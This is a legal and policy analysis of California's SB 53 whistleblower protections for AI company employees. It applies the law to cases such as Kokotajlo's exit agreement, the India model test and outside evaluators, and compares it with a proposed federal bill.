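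The complaint about subjectivity is partly right, because SB 53 requires the danger to result from a "catastrophic risk", so the employee also has to estimate whether the harm could reach the law's threshold. LawAI worries that this will discourage reports, because AI risks are new and hard to quantify. Theّ words "specific and substantial" are not the problem. Federal law has used almost the same phrase for decades and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The business groups and the law's critics agree that the standard is unclear, but the business groups would remove the protection, while the critics would lower the threshold.

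### What other rules limit silencing agreements?

Rule 21F-17, the federal rule behind the 2024 complaint to the SEC, can make it unlawful to enforce a confidentiality agreement, or threaten to, against someone who reports to the agency. It applies to companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange and protects people who aren't employees, so it could help an outside evaluator as well as a staff researcher. But it covers only reports of securities violations. It could protect an employee who reported that a company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who reported a danger that the company had described honestly.

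California also limits exit agreements. Under section 12964.5 of the Government Code, a non-disparagement clause that restricts what a departing employee can say about the workplace must state that the employee may still discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Unlike the whistleblower laws, this section protects public statements too. The employer must also tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline was probably just long enough. The section does not protect a former employee who publicly criticises something dangerous but lawful.

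### Four cases under the old law and the new

In the table, "old" means section 1102.5 and California's limits on exit agreements. "New" means those rules plus SB 53, as if SB 53 had applied in full to OpenAI at the time.

| Case | Does the law cover the person? | Does the subject qualify? | Is the recipient permitted? | Is the contract term void? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign the exit agreement | Old: yes, while employed. New: probably, while employed | No under both, because he had reported nothing | No under both, because he wanted to speak publicly | Old: only where it bars talk of unlawful conduct. New: also where it blocks a protected report |
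| A signatory of the letter takes a safety concern to the press | Old: yes, if still employed. New: depends on the job | Old: only a violation. New: also a catastrophic danger | No under both | Only where it bars talk of unlawful conduct |
| An employee reports the India test to the Attorney General | Yes under both | Old: probably not. New: yes, if the framework required approval | Yes under both | Old: arguable. New: yes for covered employees, if the subject qualifies |
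| An outside evaluator reports a dangerous model to the Attorney General | No under both | Old: only a violation. New: would qualify if an employee reported it | Yes under both, for employees | No, apart from reports to the SEC |

#### Kokotajlo's refusal

Whistleblower laws protect people who report something, and Kokotajlo had not reported anything when he risked his equity by refusing to sign. SB 53 bans retaliation "for disclosing" information, so it would not have stopped the company from cancelling his equity over that refusal.

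SB 53 would also have left most of the agreement in force, because OpenAI's release already allowed reports to government agencies. The clause requiring the chief operating officer's consent to disclose proprietary information would have been most at risk, if a court thought it applied to reports to the Attorney General. The promise not to disparage the company would have remained in force.

Kokotajlo might have had a better case as an employee claiming his pay. California restricts employers from making workers sign away claims in order to receive wages they have already earned. But a court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's profit participation units counted as wages.

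SB 53 would have made one practical difference by requiring OpenAI to tell covered employees that they could go to the Attorney General. This might have helped people who wrongly believed that their contracts forbade it.

#### A signatory who wants to speak publicly

Four current OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously. If one of them had taken confidential safety information to a newspaper, neither whistleblower law would have protected that employee, regardless of their job or how serious the danger was. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. An employee could go to the Attorney General first, but would not gain a right to go public if no action followed.

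The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a critique of the early 2025 draft, recommended protecting employees who went public because the state had mishandled their report, the danger was urgent, or they feared that someone would destroy the evidence. The group cited the European Union's whistleblower directive and the right to warn letter as precedents. Lawmakers did not adopt the recommendation.

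A signatory who preferred to tell Congress, as William Saunders did, would have had uncertain protection. The older law protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, but only about violations. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic dangers to a "federal authority", but Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, questions whether that includes members of Congress, as does LawAI. Sarbanes-Oxley names Congress, so California's lawmakers had a model for clearer wording.

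Eight of the thirteen signatories had already left their companies. SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for certain risks and does not mention former employees. A court might extend the protection to people who learned of a danger while doing the job, but former employees cannot be sure of that. This uncertainty matters at OpenAI, which can still affect former employees' wealth by deciding who may sell shares.

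#### An employee who reports the India test

In 2022 no law required OpenAI and Microsoft to get their joint safety board's approval before testing a model on the public. Unless some other law applied, an employee who complained that they had skipped this approval would have had no violation to report. Section 1102.5, the older rule, would not have protected that employee even for complaining to a manager, because it covers internal reports only when the employee suspects a violation.

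Under SB 53, a report of catastrophic danger would probably not have been protected, since Rosie Campbell testified that the model posed no huge risk. A report that OpenAI broke its own framework could have been protected if the framework had promised the board's approval. Any employee could have taken that report to the Attorney General, and would have needed reasonable cause to believe it, not proof. Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, but a reliable colleague's description could give someone reasonable cause.

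Protection would still have depended on who received the report. OpenAI's directors have authority over its staff, so a covered employee could have reported to them with protection. The joint safety board is a harder case because some of its members worked for Microsoft. Those members were neither the employee's superiors nor covered employees of OpenAI, so a report to them might not have been protected.

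#### An outside evaluator under contract

An evaluator may find the most alarming evidence of anyone in these cases but has the weakest legal position. Neither whistleblower law covers independent contractors, although LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that they are really an employee. Staff of an evaluation firm may have rights against their own employer when they report a violation, but those rights don't stop an AI company from ending the firm's contract.

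Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a non-disclosure agreement can bar an evaluator from reporting a catastrophic danger to a regulator, the public, or even the AI company's own board. SB 53's ban on such contracts applies only to covered employees.

An evaluator does have one official channel, because SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. The channel also covers only incidents that have already happened, not warnings about a dangerous model. Reporting an incident doesn't protect the evaluator from being sued for breach of contract or from losing future work.

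### How strong are the criticisms of SB 53?

The narrow group of covered employees has drawn the most criticism. The Signals Network, which had supported an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning" in comments to Winshell. Winshell compared SB 53 with federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries, and found that they protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards that break no law. California's healthcare law also protects patients who report unsafe care. Winshell says contractors often outnumber employees in AI.

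This comparison also weakens Senator Wiener's claim that protecting reports of practices that may be legal is a "very bold new step." SB 53 extends this protection to a group of AI employees who lacked it in California, but lawmakers had long given it to workers in other dangerous industries.

However, Winshell went too far in reporting that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but these categories determine which employees are covered based on their jobs, not what those employees may report. Section 1107.1 protects a report that the company's activities "pose" a danger, including one that has not yet hurt anyone. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told Winshell that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable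 cause, not proof, though this may not do much to reassure an employee deciding whether to risk a career.

The high harm threshold is more open to criticism. LawAI calls it unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. SB 53 also requires that the harm come from a single incident, so an employee might have no catastrophic risk to report if a model could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents.

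Critics also point to an exception for lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin compares such activity to the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. Winshell points out that the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before lawmakers added the exception. An employee who thought a military use of a model was recklessly dangerous but legal could not rely on SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

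#### Penalties and damages

The fine for retaliation is capped at $10,000, so deterrence depends mostly on lawsuits, and lawyers disagree about what an employee could win. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees. LawAI thinks a whistleblower could also recover damages. Luskin finds the statute unclear because whistleblower laws usually spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and this one does not.

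The text supports Luskin's caution. Section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and legal fees, but it adds that employees keep their remedies under all other state laws, so an employee who reports a violation can also sue under the older rule. That rule doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. That person may have to rely on the general principle that an employer can't fire someone for reasons contrary to public policy. The employees to whom SB 53 gave a new right may therefore have the least certain claim to damages.

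Luskin also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which can keep a dispute out of open court. OpenAI's exit agreement contained one.

#### Can the Attorney General act on a report?

The Attorney General has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law. He may pass the report to the federal government, but LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either.

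Ganz and Koch see the government's limited AI expertise as another obstacle. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, so the result may reflect only a few people's views. They were encouraged that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert.

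They also hoped that the Office of Emergency Services would give companies detailed instructions on assessing risks, so that less would depend on individual employees. The statute gives limited grounds for that hope, because it lets companies decide how to do the assessments.

SB 53 lets covered employees use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the privacy committee's summary of the hotline law, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but the guarantee doesn't clearly extend beyond that stage. LawAI's criticism that reports to the Attorney General have no guarantee of confidentiality therefore needs a qualification.

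### The case for narrow protections

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the limits, telling Winshell that if too many people had protection, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". He also took seriously the companies' fears of losing trade secrets and of whistleblowers dragging them through public disputes. LawAI accepts that the narrow group has one advantage, because people responsible for managing the most serious risks are likely to make well-informed reports.

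Protecting secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report but a weaker reason to limit who may make one, because a billing engineer who writes confidentially to the Attorney General reveals no more to the public than a safety researcher who does the same. An unmanageable number of reports also seems unlikely, since the AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people are in a position to make one.

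Supporters can also argue that a narrow law was better than another veto, since Newsom had already rejected SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised its "clear whistleblower protections". The bill passed the Senate's final vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan. But no senator had voted against the earlier version of SB 53, which protected all employees, so the broader protection evidently didn't cause the later opposition.

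The September cuts also didn't satisfy the business groups, which still objected to the whistleblower provisions. The public record doesn't show what Newsom would have accepted, so it is harder to tell whether the cuts won him over.

### Would the federal bill do better?

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees across the AI industry who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Luskin notes that the Act would also cover former employees and independent contractors, and override agreements to arbitrate disputes.

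Under that bill, the outside evaluator would go from almost no protection to fairly strong protection. A former OpenAI researcher could report to the federal government without first showing that they still counted as an employee under SB 53. Someone reporting the India test would still have to show either a violation or a substantial danger, and might fail. The bill protects reports to the government and within the company, so it would not help a signatory who wanted to go to the press. Kokotajlo would have kept a clearer right to approach regulators, but the bill would again not have protected him if he criticised OpenAI publicly, as he wanted to.

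In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. As of late August, neither the amendment nor Grassley's original bill had become law.

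Congress could also weaken California's law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Employees could lose their new protections if Congress treated those protections as AI regulation rather than ordinary employment law and did not replace them with federal ones.

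New York's AI safety law, passed in December 2025, simply relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, according to Winshell. LawAI notes that this whistleblower law extends to contractors, so an evaluator in New York could have a stronger claim than one in California.

### What has happened since January 2026?

No report to California's Attorney General under SB 53 and no lawsuit under section 1107.1 has become public. This is weak evidence that nobody has used the law, because reports are exempt from public records requests, employees have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the state may take months to investigate.

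A case can easily fall outside the law's terms, as the known disputes of 2026 show. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Harm to children from a chatbot would not normally fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some law.

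OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October. Both were probably covered employees under SB 53, given their work on the Hugging Face investigation. But Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR. The law would help him more if he could show that OpenAI had punished him for raising a catastrophic danger or a violation with his managers.

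Outsiders know less about what companies now tell their staff, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full policy by January 2026. If a company's policy contains only a vague promise not to retaliate, covered employees can now rely on SB 53 instead, provided their report meets the law's conditions.

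The law also lets companies largely decide how to design the anonymous internal channel. The channel must be "reasonable", but LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't say who should run it. A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom employees might want to report. The law doesn't explicitly stop the company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, and if only covered employees can use the channel, the company may have few people to suspect.

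The first official figures should come from the Attorney General, who must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of covered employees' reports "beginning January 1, 2027", though the statute doesn't clearly require the first summary to be ready on that date. Each summary will include only anonymised and combined information about reports his office has reviewed. He doesn't have to count reports that employees made inside their companies or to federal authorities, or reports made under the older law by employees outside the covered group.
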